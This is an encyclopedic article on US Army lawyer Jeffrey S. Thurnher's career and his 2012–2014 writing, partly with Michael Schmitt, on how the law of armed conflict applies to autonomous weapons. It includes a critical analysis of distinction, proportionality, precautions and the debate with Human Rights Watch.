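# Jeffrey S. Thurnher: US Army lawyer and writer on the law of autonomous weapons

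## Career in the Army and the law he practised

Jeffrey S. Thurnher is a US Army lawyer who writes about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once switched on. He examines how the law of armed conflict (the international rules on the conduct of war, also called international humanitarian law) applies to them. He is best known for work from 2012 and 2013, when he taught at the US Naval War College and became an early defender of the view that such weapons could be lawful. His best-known piece is *Out of the Loop*, written with Michael N. Schmitt and published in the Harvard National Security Journal in May 2013.

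The public record of Thurnher's life is short, consisting mainly of the biographical notes printed with his articles and of an undated profile, *COL Jeffrey S. Thurnher*, on Articles of War, a website at the US Military Academy in West Point.

### From intelligence officer to army lawyer

Thurnher comes from Woodbridge, Virginia. At the University of Virginia he went through the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC), which trains students to become officers while they study for a degree. Most of the early dates come from a note to his 2008 article in *The Army Lawyer*, a Department of the Army publication. He earned his bachelor's degree in 1996 and went to Germany the next year as assistant intelligence officer of an infantry battalion in Vilseck. From 1999 to 2000 he led a platoon of the 101st Military Intelligence Battalion in Würzburg and Kosovo, then spent a year on the battalion's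 operations staff.

He left Germany in 2001 and earned a law degree from the College of William and Mary in 2004. He then became a judge advocate, an Army officer who serves as a lawyer. His first three legal jobs were at Fort Leonard Wood, Missouri, and had little to do with combat. He began as an administrative law attorney, advising the base on regulations and internal investigations. In 2005 he became trial counsel, the prosecutor at a court-martial. From 2006 to 2007 he ran the claims office, which handles requests for compensation for loss or damage.

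Thurnher earned his second law degree, a Master of Laws, at the Army's law school in Charlottesville, Virginia. The note dates the degree to 2007, but 2008 is more likely. Captain Gal Asael, an Israeli officer on the same course, dates his own degree to 2008, and Thurnher was still running the claims office in 2007.

Thurnher wrote "Drowning in Blackwater", the article in *The Army Lawyer*, for that course. It opens with the shooting in Nisour Square, Baghdad, on 16 September 2007, when guards from the private security company Blackwater, who were escorting American diplomats, opened fire in the crowded square and seventeen Iraqis died. The United States had an estimated 180,000 contractors supporting its operations in Iraq that year. Thurnher argued that armed contractors were damaging the campaign against the insurgency, because many Iraqis did not distinguish them from soldiers and blamed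 the United States for what they did. They were also hard to hold to account, because the occupation authority had given them immunity from Iraqi courts and Washington had sent too few officials to enforce its own rules. He proposed a single command responsible for all contractors, stricter screening and training, and better ways to investigate and prosecute misconduct, but he did not call for an end to their use. Four years later he took a similar position on autonomous weapons, which he thought were lawful in most circumstances but needed extra controls.

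In 2009 Thurnher won the Military Prize of the Lieber Society, the group within the American Society of International Law that studies the law of armed conflict. The prize is open to members of any country's armed forces. According to Griggs's *Another busy year* (2009), the following year's contest offered $500, a certificate and a year's membership of the parent society for a paper of up to 35 single-spaced pages, published or not, with a preference for practical problems. Griggs's *2008 Annual Meeting* (2008) reports that Brigadier-General Kenneth Watkin, the head of the Canadian military's legal service, won in 2008 for an article on proportionality. It is uncertain which of Thurnher's papers won. "Drowning in Blackwater" is a guess, based on its date and length and the fact that part of it deals with the law of war.

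### Advising commanders

By July 2008 Thurnher was a major and the brigade judge advocate of the 4th Brigade Combat Team, 4th Infantry Division, at Fort Carson, Colorado. A brigade judge advocate is the senior lawyer of a formation of several thousand soldiers. A faculty member's entry at the U.S. Naval War College describes the equivalent post in a regiment as "Command Legal Advisor/In-House Counsel". Like a company lawyer, the brigade judge advocate advises a client, in this case the commander, on questions that range from discipline to whether an air strike is lawful. Thurnher also served as a brigade judge advocate in Afghanistan. The profile gives no year, but the tour probably fell between mid-2008 and late 2012, by which time he was teaching.

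Commanders decide on targets after taking legal advice. *Legal Perspective from the EUCOM Targeting Cell*, an account of this work at the US military's European Command, says that legal advisers make recommendations but do not approve or disapprove targets. Their advice can favour restraint or support the right to use force. In a report on a training exercise, the U.S. Army Reserve likened the lawyer's subsequent briefing to oral argument before an appeal court, with the commander and her staff asking hypothetical questions to find the limits of the guidance. A judge advocate who has done this work for a living will tend to see the law as something a commander applies, under pressure, to a particular attack, and Thurnher's later writing clearly reflects this view.

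Later, as a lieutenant colonel, he was legal adviser to the German-Netherlands corps, one of NATO's rapid deployment headquarters. According to the U.S. Army's *USANATO Judge Advocate Talks Future Weapons at NATO Legal Conference*, he gave a featured talk on autonomous weapons to NATO lawyers and legal scholars in Thessaloniki, Greece, on 15 January. The year must be 2014 or later, since he was still a major in Newport in January 2013.

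NATO legal advisers work on more than targeting. According to the NATO Legal Gazette (2023), the alliance's school at Oberammergau trains them in rules of engagement (a force's orders on when it may shoot), cyber law, claims against NATO, and jurisdiction over troops stationed in another member's territory. Exercises also take up their time, and another US Army judge advocate at the same corps, headquartered in Münster, wrote in issue 37 of the NATO Legal Gazette (2023) about the difficulties exercises pose for a legal adviser.

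Thurnher's latest and most senior post on record is in the 82d Airborne Division, the Army's parachute division at Fort Bragg, North Carolina. His profile on Articles of War lists him as a colonel and the division's staff judge advocate, the chief lawyer who runs its legal office and advises the commanding general directly.

### The Naval War College

Thurnher became a writer on weapons through the teaching post he held between the brigade and the NATO corps. He taught at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, which educates officers from all the services in mid-career and above. Its International Law Department teaches them the law that governs military operations. His byline in *No One at the Controls* (2012), an article for the military journal Joint Force Quarterly, places him on the department's faculty in late 2012. So does the note to *The Law That Applies to Autonomous Weapon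 Systems* (2013), a briefing by him that the American Society of International Law published on 18 January 2013. According to the same note, the opinions are his own and not those of the college, the Pentagon or the government.

Thurnher was not the first Army lawyer at the Naval War College. Howard Levie, the Army judge advocate who drafted much of the Korean War armistice, spent a year there as Charles H. Stockton Professor of International Law after retiring from the Army. He later returned to lecture on the Geneva Conventions, and in 1994 the college named a military chair of operational law after him.

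The Stockton name now also belongs to the college's Stockton Center for International Law, whose staff overlaps with the college's teachers of international law. Kevin Brew, a Navy lawyer, was both a military professor of international law and the Center's deputy from 2016 to 2018, according to the U.S. Naval War College's *Kevin Michael Brew*. Durward Johnson, a later Army judge advocate, has been a professor at the Center and its associate director for the law of land warfare, according to Lawfare's *Durward Johnson*. Thurnher's bylines from 2012 and January 2013 mention only the department, and no other record ties him to the Center.

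### The rules on attack

The law Thurnher taught comes from treaties and custom. The main treaty on attacks is Additional Protocol I, which states adopted in 1977 as a supplement to the Geneva Conventions of 1949. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and the United States has not joined this one. Customary law binds all states, and a rule becomes customary when states generally follow it and regard it as law. For example, Schmitt notes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2013) that custom forbids biological weapons even against enemy soldiers, so the ban applies even to a state that has joined no treaty against them.

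Much therefore depends on which parts of the Protocol are also custom. In 2005 the International Committee of the Red Cross published a study listing the rules it considered customary. The United States did not accept its findings, and the chief lawyers of the State Department and the Pentagon wrote to the Committee in 2006 to explain why. Thurnher observed that the United States has nonetheless treated many of the Protocol's provisions as binding in practice. He gave the example of the ban on indiscriminate attacks, since the United States follows a similar rule under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. He wrote that the United States "appears to recognize" the rules he relied on as custom, which falls short of a formal American commitment to each of them. But it is enough to prevent anyone from defending an American weapon simply on the ground that the Senate never ratified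 the Protocol.

Three of these rules matter most for autonomous weapons.

The first is distinction. Attackers must tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A gunner may fire on a column of enemy trucks but not on the market it has just passed. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, which can be hard to judge. A man digging beside a road at night may be burying a bomb or clearing a ditch. Thurnher conceded in 2012 that machines would struggle with such cases, but added that humans do too. Distinction is still the centre of the dispute. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) defends autonomous weapons against the charge that they cannot reliably separate lawful targets from protected people.

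Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected collateral damage, meaning incidental harm to civilians and their property, would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Both the harm and the advantage are judged by what the attacker expected before the attack. If a commander bombs an ammunition dump after checking that the road beside it is empty, and a bus turns the corner as the bomb falls, the deaths do not by themselves make the attack unlawful. If the same commander had expected to kill thirty villagers to destroy one truck, the attack would very likely have been unlawful even if everyone had survived. There is no formula for what counts as excessive. Lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time.

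Precautions in attack are the steps an attacker must take beforehand. Article 57 of the Protocol requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, taking account of both humanitarian and military considerations, so attackers with more time and better equipment must do more. A battery commander with a drone overhead and an hour to spare should look at a building again before shelling it. If a guided missile is available and would destroy the building as surely as a barrage while endangering fewer people nearby, the commander should use it. The law requires less of a platoon under fire from the same building, because the platoon can do much less.

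An attack has to satisfy all three rules. Thurnher's 2012 article instead used four principles: military necessity, distinction, proportionality and the ban on unnecessary suffering. It had no separate heading for precautions. The 2013 briefing listed precautions as a core requirement alongside distinction and proportionality, and he thought that judging whether an attacker had taken every feasible step might be one of the hardest tasks for a machine.

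### Degrees of autonomy

Thurnher used the definition of an autonomous weapon system in Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapons that the Department of Defense issued in November 2012. Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. Many weapons steer themselves, and some are technically very advanced, but a weapon meets this definition only if it can select its own targets.

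The directive classes a fire-and-forget missile as semi-autonomous because a human picks its target. A soldier finds a tank in the sight, locks the missile on to it and launches. The missile then guides itself, so the soldier can take cover. An armed drone like the Predator needs even more human involvement, because a crew on the ground flies it and fires its weapons by remote control.

Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system, can go further. In automatic mode, its radar and computer detect an incoming missile, classify it as a threat and launch an interceptor, while operators watch and can call off the engagement. The directive's term for this is a human-supervised autonomous weapon system. Thurnher's example was the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun on Navy ships that can find, track and destroy anti-ship missiles by itself. Such defences exist because a human may be too slow to aim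 and fire at each incoming missile. For the same reason, the supervisor may have only seconds to stop an engagement.

Engineers and lawyers also describe a weapon's autonomy by the human's place in the "loop" of decisions that ends in an attack. A person is in the loop of a semi-autonomous weapon, on the loop of a supervised one, and out of the loop when the weapon selects and attacks targets with nobody in a position to intervene. Most people call this last kind fully autonomous. In 2012 both the Pentagon and Human Rights Watch, which wanted a ban, accepted that no such weapon yet existed. Phalanx and Patriot had been in service for decades, so this is true only if "fully" excludes supervised systems. The International Committee of the Red Cross instead counts any weapon with autonomy in the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets, which can include air defences already in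 use. People who disagree about banning autonomous weapons may therefore be talking about different weapons.

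## How autonomous weapons became his subject

The first sign of Thurnher's interest in autonomous weapons is a footnote in his 2012 article, where he supports a point about civilian casualties with his own notes from a Naval War College workshop on the law of unmanned vessels. The notes date from 20 March 2012, the workshop's first day. He therefore attended, but it is unclear from the notes whether he was already on the faculty.

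Andrew Norris, a Coast Guard captain in the International Law Department, ran the two-day meeting of more than two dozen engineers and lawyers. In Navy News Service's *Technical, Legal Experts Discuss Role of Unmanned Maritime Vessels* (2012), Norris called it the first time that experts from the two fields had met to discuss such craft. Some of the legal questions were about navigation. *Seabots Are Coming Here* (2012), a paper that opens with the workshop, discusses whether an unmanned craft counts as a vessel under the international rules for preventing collisions, and whether it should have priority over other ships. Two years later the college held a workshop on autonomous weapons. Amann (2014), in *Naval War College workshop mulls law & autonomous weapons/robot warriors*, lists among the workshop's questions how far humans must control the decision to kill.

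Thurnher took from the 2012 workshop the point that proportionality may allow more collateral damage when the target is very valuable, or when the enemy is a declared hostile force in a high-intensity war. The latest source he cited dates from 25 April 2012, so he probably finished the article some weeks or months after the workshop. He relied heavily on two books from 2009, P. W. Singer's *Wired for War* and Armin Krishnan's *Killer Robots*. He also used a volume the college published in 2011, in which Darren Stewart raised several of the objections that Thurnher later answered.

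### "No One at the Controls"

Joint Force Quarterly published the article in its last issue of 2012. Thurnher wrote it for operational commanders, the officers who plan and run military campaigns. A summary of his argument was circulating on an information-security mailing list by 26 October, more than three weeks before Human Rights Watch called for a ban, so he was not responding to that call.

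Thurnher called the weapons "lethal autonomous robots" and included machines on land, in the air, and on or under the sea. He cited two existing technologies as evidence that they were coming: IBM's Watson, the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, and Google's seven driverless cars, which had driven about 140,000 miles in California with only occasional human help. Both used machine learning, in which a computer learns from examples, and he expected future weapons to use it to decide whether and how to attack. But neither Watson nor the cars had to distinguish fighters from civilians or cope with an enemy trying to deceive them.

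He gave three military reasons for wanting such weapons. First, a single remotely piloted aircraft needs scores of people, including pilots, technicians and intelligence analysts. The American fleet had grown from fewer than 50 unmanned aircraft in 2000 to over 7,000 in 2010, and he expected budget cuts to shrink the uniformed force. Second, human controllers might be too slow to direct drones in future battles, and a force without full autonomy might lose to one that had it. Third, an enemy who can block satellite links or break into a network can disable any drone that depends on a distant operator.

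Of these three reasons for full autonomy, only jamming clearly requires a weapon that can choose its target when nobody can intervene. A drone that flies itself and sorts its own video would need far fewer staff, and a person could still approve each strike. Speed is a better argument than staffing, but the ships' guns and air defences that most needed speed in 2012 already worked under human supervision.

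At the time, American policy kept a human in the loop for lethal decisions. Thurnher thought legal uncertainty was one of the main reasons, and he set out to resolve that uncertainty. He concluded that the law of armed conflict would permit autonomous targeting "under most circumstances", and tested this conclusion against his four principles.

He expected headquarters to program the robot with specific targets or types of target. If these were all military objectives, the robot would satisfy military necessity by attacking nothing else. On distinction, he expected image recognition to pick out uniforms and markings reliably. He thought a robot would have an advantage against fighters dressed as civilians, since it need not protect itself and could hold its fire until somebody shot at it. It would also comply with the rule against unnecessary suffering as long as it carried ordinary ammunition.

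He was least sure about proportionality, because he thought it unclear whether a robot's judgement could ever meet the standard of a reasonable commander. He therefore suggested that a commander could use robots only where the law tolerates more collateral damage, or could set a limit on expected civilian casualties for each mission. If the limit were two deaths and the robot estimated four, it would have to hold its fire and ask a human.

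### His replies to the critics

Thurnher thought the case against autonomous weapons was strong enough to need an answer. He replied to the objection about accountability by arguing that the responsibility of states was enough. He also answered objections about human decision-making, abhorrent weapons and proportionality.

Some critics held that the law assumes a human makes the decision to kill, and that removing humans from that decision would be immoral. Thurnher answered that the law is flexible and has adapted to submarines, helicopters and nuclear weapons. This is his weakest reply, because submarines changed where a commander fought from but a person still chose the target, and the critics objected that nobody would choose the target of an autonomous weapon. He also wrote that the law "can evolve" to cover these weapons, which is a weaker claim than saying it already permits them.

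Others compared autonomous weapons to blinding lasers, which states have banned as abhorrent. Thurnher replied that people object to such lasers because of the injury they cause, whereas an autonomous weapon would fire the same munitions as a crewed one and differ only in who or what controls it. His reply works for the rule against unnecessary suffering, because that rule concerns the effect on the victim. It will not persuade anyone who finds it abhorrent for a machine to choose whom to kill.

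The objection about proportionality was that a robot can count expected casualties but cannot weigh a situation "holistically". Thurnher replied that the commander may already have done the weighing when setting the acceptable level of harm, and that in any case the law requires only a balance between harm and advantage, not a holistic judgement. The first argument is stronger, and he and Schmitt later developed it. The second is hard to reconcile with his account earlier in the article, where he treats proportionality as a judgement call that humans have always made. If "excessive" means what a reasonable commander would find excessive, comparing two numbers may not be enough.

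### Four controls for commanders

Having argued that the weapons would usually be lawful, Thurnher advised commanders to add controls of their own.

The robot's software should contain the current rules of engagement and any national caveats, which are limits that individual governments place on their own troops. When the rules changed, commanders would have to update the robot quickly, or recall and reprogram it if it could not be updated in the field. He expected the most trouble with underwater craft, which may have no regular contact with headquarters.

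Thurnher also thought commanders should limit where robots fight and what they attack. He favoured places with few civilians, such as the deep sea or the Korean demilitarised zone. He thought robots might suit particularly high-value targets regardless of location.

Thurnher also recommended using robots mainly against declared hostile forces. Soldiers may fire on any member of such a force, so a uniform or the outline of a tank can be enough to identify a target. In a counterinsurgency, the right to fire more often depends on what a person does, so a robot would have to interpret behaviour. He suggested that commanders might avoid using robots in irregular wars and in emergencies where the target was not on a preset list.

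The last control he proposed was a human override. A commander should be able to shut down or recall a robot immediately, and the robot should have to seek guidance before attacking in certain cases, such as when estimated civilian harm exceeds the limit. He added that the person giving guidance must clearly understand the situation the robot faces, or the check becomes a "rubber stamp".

The law already requires part of what Thurnher presented as prudence. If a robot cannot tell farmers from insurgents, a commander who sends it into a village where they mix has broken the rule of distinction. Thurnher advised against using the robots in the kind of war the United States had been fighting for the previous decade in Iraq and Afghanistan, so on those wars he was closer to the critics than his conclusion suggests. His phrase "most circumstances" is plausible only for the future wars he had in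 mind, where the threats he named were Chinese jamming and swarms of Iranian patrol boats.

The advice on high-value targets has a different weakness in that it does not protect civilians. Keeping a robot underwater protects them because few of them are there. Thurnher was right that commanders would have "fewer proportionality concerns" when sending a robot after an important enemy commander in a town, but this benefits the attackers, because the law allows more civilian deaths when the target is more important.

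The override is even harder to reconcile with the rest of the article. Thurnher wanted robots that could go on fighting after an enemy had cut their communications. Such a robot cannot receive a recall order, new rules of engagement or an answer to its request for guidance. It could stop attacking when it lost contact, but then jamming would defeat it just as it defeats a remotely piloted drone. If it kept attacking, the commander could not override it when doing so might matter most. Thurnher saw part of this problem in the case of underwater craft, but he did not say whether the override or the ability to fight without communications should take priority.

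None of these concessions justifies a ban. A weapon unfit for a crowded town may still be fit for the open sea, and rules about where and when to use it deal with that difference better than prohibition does. Thurnher actively promoted the technology, writing that the United States "should fully commit itself" to fully autonomous targeting so that rivals would not overtake it, and he urged commanders to take the lead.

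### A more guarded paper

The subject became a public controversy in November 2012. On 19 November, *Losing Humanity*, a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, found that fully autonomous weapons could not meet legal standards and called for a ban. Two days later the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, which required senior approval and legal reviews for such weapons but did not forbid them.

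Thurnher took both documents as the starting point for his paper of 18 January 2013 for the American Society of International Law. He went through the rules that a weapon must satisfy, and ended by saying that states might yet ban autonomous weapons or might use them widely. The paper is much more cautious than the article. He made no military case for the weapons, did not ask the United States to commit itself to anything, and did not repeat his claim that they would be lawful in most circumstances.

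He now thought that proportionality "may present a significant challenge". A robot would have to estimate the harm to civilians and compare it with the military value of the target, which can change quickly. A bridge, for example, loses much of its value once approaching enemy tanks have crossed it. Thurnher suggested a sliding scale of target values that human operators would update regularly, though this also depends on a working link to the robot. He wrote that these problems would have to be solved for the weapons to comply with the law.

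He was also more doubtful that autonomous weapons could tell civilians from soldiers in difficult surroundings. A weapon with little ability to do so might be good enough in a desert or underwater, but even one with the best sensors might fail in a city.

The law on precautions could also forbid an autonomous weapon whenever a different system was feasible and would protect civilians better. In a footnote, Thurnher added that the law could require an autonomous weapon if using it was feasible and safer for civilians.

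The change of tone may owe more to the readership than to any change of mind, since the Society publishes these briefings for the press, policymakers and the public, and takes no position on their subjects. But the substance changed too. In 2012 he presented strict rules of engagement and limits on where a robot fights as extra safeguards for a prudent commander. In January 2013 he described such rules, with limits on area and time, as ways for operators to help meet the legal requirement of proportionality.

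### Schmitt and the joint article

In the January paper, Thurnher cited a draft by Michael N. Schmitt for the distinction between a weapon that is unlawful in itself and a lawful weapon used unlawfully. Schmitt was chairman of the International Law Department and far better known than Thurnher. He was general editor of the *Tallinn Manual*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber warfare, and had already argued in print with writers from Human Rights Watch over the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

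The draft became an essay in the Harvard National Security Journal's online features in February. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, called the organisation's reports "deservedly influential" but rejected its proposed ban as legally unsound and premature. He also cited Thurnher's 2012 article, so each had used the other's work before they published together.

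Their joint article followed in May, by which time Thurnher was a lieutenant colonel. Schmitt and Thurnher acknowledged that it "derives in part" from Schmitt's essay, and many passages of legal analysis are almost identical. The additions are easy to identify by comparing the two texts.

The joint article's largest borrowing from Thurnher is the military case for autonomous weapons. It repeats his points about staffing, jamming and speed, and adds an estimate that one Predator needs at least fifty-five people. In 2012 he urged the United States to commit itself to autonomous targeting. In the joint article, he and Schmitt instead predict that practical pressures will probably lead the country to give up keeping a human in the loop. His idea of a robot that holds its fire until attacked reappears in a new section on what a weapon should do when there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian.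 Schmitt had previously covered doubt more briefly, as part of his discussion of distinction.

Another new section deals with subjectivity, meaning the value judgements that the law requires and machines cannot make. It includes the problem that a weapon's settings may be out of date by the time it attacks. Neither man had written about subjectivity at length before, though the idea of a machine that stops at a preset limit and asks for guidance is close to the triggers in Thurnher's 2012 article. A short passage covers whether a weapon's designers could be liable for war crimes.

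Schmitt and Thurnher also cited an interview with Alan Schultz, of the Naval Research Laboratory's centre for autonomous systems, to support their claim that robots will not "go rogue". They do not say which of them interviewed Schultz, in Washington on 25 September 2012, but it was probably Thurnher, whose own article was about to appear. Schmitt made the same claim in February without citing the interview.

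Thurnher's other recorded collaborator from this period was Major Timothy Kelly, with whom he held a panel discussion on collateral damage estimation at the college on 23 October 2012. Schmitt referred readers to the recording. The procedure predicts how many civilians an attack is likely to kill or injure, based on factors such as the weapon's precision and blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the chance that people are inside. Since it relies largely on data and formulas, Schmitt had no doubt that a machine could do something similar. The estimate determines how senior the approving officer must be, and that officer still has to judge whether the military gain justifies the expected harm.

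## Whether autonomous weapons are unlawful in themselves or only in some uses

The legal case against autonomous weapons rests mainly on the rules of distinction and proportionality. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that a machine could not comply with either, because both require a human ability to understand other people and judge a situation.

In the wars the United States and Israel had been fighting, the enemy often wore no uniform, so soldiers had to identify fighters by their conduct. A sensor may detect a gun but not what the person holding it intends to do. The organisation imagined two children playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother running up and shouting at them to stop. A soldier who understood her fear would hold fire, but a machine might register only two armed people and a third running towards it. On this view, reading a person's intention requires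 some capacity to identify with them, so better cameras would not help.

Human Rights Watch illustrated the problem of proportionality with an autonomous aircraft that finds an enemy leader in a city. As cars came and went, or a school bus drove up, the aircraft would have to keep revising its estimate of civilian harm and weighing it against the value of killing that leader at that point in the war. Human Rights Watch argued that nobody could program the aircraft in advance for every situation. It also doubted that any algorithm could reproduce the judgement proportionality requires, which the Red Cross commentary on Additional Protocol I calls a question of "common sense and good faith" for commanders.

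The case is strongest against autonomous weapons that target people in towns and much weaker against those that target submarines, but the organisation drew the same conclusion about both.

### The two legal tests

Schmitt and Thurnher replied that Human Rights Watch had treated two separate questions as one. Weapons law determines whether a weapon is unlawful in itself, and targeting law determines whether a particular use of it is lawful. A rifle is a lawful weapon, but a soldier who shoots a prisoner with it breaks the law. Commanders must comply with both bodies of law, but a breach of targeting law makes only that use unlawful, not the weapon itself.

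A weapon is unlawful in itself if it causes unnecessary suffering, if nobody can aim it at a lawful target, or if nobody can control its effects. Schmitt and Thurnher argued that autonomy alone does not give a weapon any of these defects. If an autonomous aircraft carried bombs whose fragments surgeons could not easily find in a wound, the combination would be unlawful because of the bombs. An autonomous cyber weapon would be unlawful if its code was likely to spread into civilian networks and do damage there.

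The main dispute is about aiming, which they illustrated with the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the Gulf War of 1990–91. The Scud was too inaccurate to hit a chosen military target in a city, so firing it at cities was unlawful. But it was not unlawful in itself, because it could strike troops in open desert, or a very large base, without seriously endangering civilians.

They applied the same reasoning to an autonomous weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers. An attacker could lawfully send it against a tank formation in a remote desert, or launch it from a warship on the high seas far from any shipping route, because there would be no civilians for it to hit. Sending it along a road used by both military and civilian traffic would be unlawful.

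They also limit this argument. The test depends on a weapon's intended use, so an anti-personnel weapon built for cities is unlawful in itself if it cannot distinguish fighters from civilians. A weapon built for empty places must be kept there by its limited range or its programming. Arguably it must also stop operating after a set time, since few places are always empty.

The argument refutes the claim that all autonomous weapons are unlawful, even if Human Rights Watch is right about what machines cannot do. But the two sides disagree less than they appear to about weapons designed to attack people in cities. If machines cannot distinguish civilians from combatants there, such weapons are unlawful by Schmitt and Thurnher's own test.

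Relying on intended use also has a weakness, because the state that builds the weapon decides what that use is. An army could approve a weapon for use in the desert and later use it unlawfully in a city, and the weapon would still be in its arsenal.

The desert example removes civilians, but the law also protects soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. A weapon that recognises only the outline of a tank may fire while the crew is climbing out with raised hands. The law requires soldiers to make their surrender clear. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Nathan Wood, a researcher on the ethics of war at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that machines can recognise the accepted signs, such as laying down arms and raising hands. Trabucco and Heller take the same view in *Beyond the Ban* (2022).

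For the wounded, Wood relies on the rule that attackers are judged by the information reasonably available to them. A pilot strafing a trench cannot see who is out of the fight and is not legally expected to. This is fair to pilots but less convincing for an army equipping a robot, because the army decides how much the robot can see and should not be able to reduce its duties by buying worse sensors.

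### Telling civilians from fighters

Schmitt and Thurnher also thought Human Rights Watch underestimated the technology. Sensors can measure an object's shape, speed and material, pick up its radio emissions, and monitor it for long periods. Humans make serious mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing.

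Trabucco and Heller describe a case much closer to the mother and the toy guns. American soldiers in Afghanistan saw people cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where there had been earlier attacks. They mistook the sickles for guns and, because they saw no headscarves, assumed the group were men. The women were using their headscarves to carry the grass. The soldiers killed one person and injured four, all aged six to seventeen. Their human sympathies did not prevent the mistake. A machine would not have been tired or afraid, but it might also have mistaken the sickles for guns.

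Whether soldiers or machines are better at distinguishing military targets from civilians and civilian objects is therefore an empirical question, and Trabucco and Heller found that nobody had compared the two systematically. They proposed breaking each legal rule into small tasks, such as recognising that a vehicle is a truck and that it carries building supplies, and then assessing soldiers and machines on each task.

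Schmitt and Thurnher maintained that autonomous weapons may not be held to a higher legal standard than weapons with human operators. If so, showing that machines make mistakes is not enough to condemn them. One reason for a higher standard is that a software fault is present in every copy of a weapon, while a frightened crew's mistake is not shared by other crews.

The law also requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Because some doubt is almost always present, Schmitt and Thurnher took the rule to apply when the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hesitate. They proposed that an autonomous weapon could use its sensor data to calculate the likelihood that a target is lawful. A small body, which might be a child's, would lower the likelihood, and a person firing a gun would raise it. If too much doubt remained, the weapon would not attack.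 Commanders could set the threshold before launch, allowing more doubt in heavy fighting than in a quiet area. Schmitt and Thurnher called their examples simplistic and expected the programming to be very difficult.

The same sensor reading can also be strong evidence that someone is a fighter in one place and weak evidence in another. Suppose a weapon flags 95 per cent of fighters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilians. On a front line where nine in ten people are fighters, more than 99 per cent of those it flags will be fighters. In a village of 1,000 people, ten of them fighters, it will flag nine or ten fighters and about fifty civilians. To set the threshold properly, a commander needs to know roughly how many fighters are present, which armies fighting insurgents often do not know.

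One solution is to program the weapon very cautiously. For wars against fighters without uniforms, Wood describes a weapon that would treat everyone as a civilian until it had conclusive evidence that they were taking part in the fighting. Carrying a gun would not always be enough, since civilians in failed states may need to carry one. The weapon would overlook many lawful targets, including lookouts and people directing mortar fire by telephone.

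### One civilian for one tank

Proportionality requires an estimate of civilian harm and a judgement of military advantage. Schmitt and Thurnher thought machines could make the estimate but would not soon be able to judge the advantage robustly. Their solution built on the preset casualty limit in Thurnher's 2012 article by setting a separate limit for each type of target.

Their example was a ceiling of one civilian death for one enemy tank, which they thought would generally be reasonable in a high-intensity war. If the ceiling was fixed, it would have to be very conservative, and the commander should not use the weapon when the fighting was too limited for destroying a tank to justify any civilian deaths. Operators could change an adjustable ceiling before launch or by remote control.

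Later weapons might adjust the ceiling themselves. They could raise it for a tank in a large concentration, because destroying the tank there brings a greater advantage than destroying the same tank on its own. They could also adjust it according to whether the tank was heading towards or away from the front.

Schmitt and Thurnher argued that a number can stand for military advantage because it is the result of a judgment a person has already made, and that judgment has to be reasonable rather than exact. They accepted that advantage depends on context. Destroying a command post in a strike that kills five civilians brings more advantage early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat. They also accepted that proportionality is not a matter of counting dead civilians against dead soldiers.

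This is persuasive as long as the weapon meets the kind of situation that the person had in mind, but it may easily meet a different one. For example, a tank driving away from the front could be retreating, fetching fuel or moving round to attack from the side, and its military value is different in each case.

The example also leaves open what the ceiling measures. If it measures expected deaths, a one-in-thirty chance of killing thirty people on a bus counts as one death, so the weapon could attack, though a commander might well refuse. A ceiling of one civilian per tank would also permit twenty deaths across twenty tanks, or more if the weapon raised the ceiling for a concentration of tanks, and somebody would still have to decide whether that total is excessive.

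Thurnher took a stricter view in a 2014 book chapter he wrote alone. In the joint article, the ceiling had to be either very conservative or adjustable. He now wrote that preset values would always have to be extremely conservative, because the operator is far from the attack and makes the judgement beforehand. This would protect civilians better but make the weapon somewhat less useful militarily.

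### Precautions and military necessity

Schmitt and Thurnher regarded the duty to choose the least harmful means as the key to the controversy. Thurnher had already noted in January 2013 that this duty could rule out an autonomous weapon. In their joint article, it does so only if a human-controlled alternative is just as likely to succeed, would harm fewer civilians and would not put its operator at significant risk. Before sending the weapon in, the attacker must also scout the area with a drone if one is available and would noticeably improve identification.

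They admitted that this rule is flexible. Risk to a pilot counts in deciding what is feasible, so an army very protective of its pilots will seldom have to choose a crewed aircraft. The rule is stricter when the alternative is a remotely piloted drone, which puts no pilot at risk either. An autonomous weapon would then need some other advantage, such as resistance to jamming.

Jonathan Herbach raised a more basic objection. He argued that nobody could gauge how much harm autonomous robots would do, so the precautions rule would keep armies from fielding them. Schmitt and Thurnher dismissed this in a footnote, saying they disagreed with both his facts and his law. The objection deserved a fuller answer, because an attacker cannot choose the less harmful of two weapons without knowing how both perform.

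Wood gives an example of how the comparison might work if the attacker did know. An enemy command centre in a city contains soldiers and five to ten civilians, and is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. A small autonomous drone would kill the soldiers but also three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that the law would require the attacker to use the drone.

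Critics may reply that the bomb kills the cleaners incidentally, whereas the drone selects and shoots them. Wood answers that only people can carry out attacks, and that once the attacker has directed the drone at a military target, what the drone then does is a process rather than a decision. The lower death toll is a strong reason to prefer the drone, but Wood's legal answer depends on treating the whole mission as one attack. If the rule on doubt applies to each shot, as Schmitt and Thurnher's threshold implies, a drone that shoots people because they are holding mops may not satisfy it.

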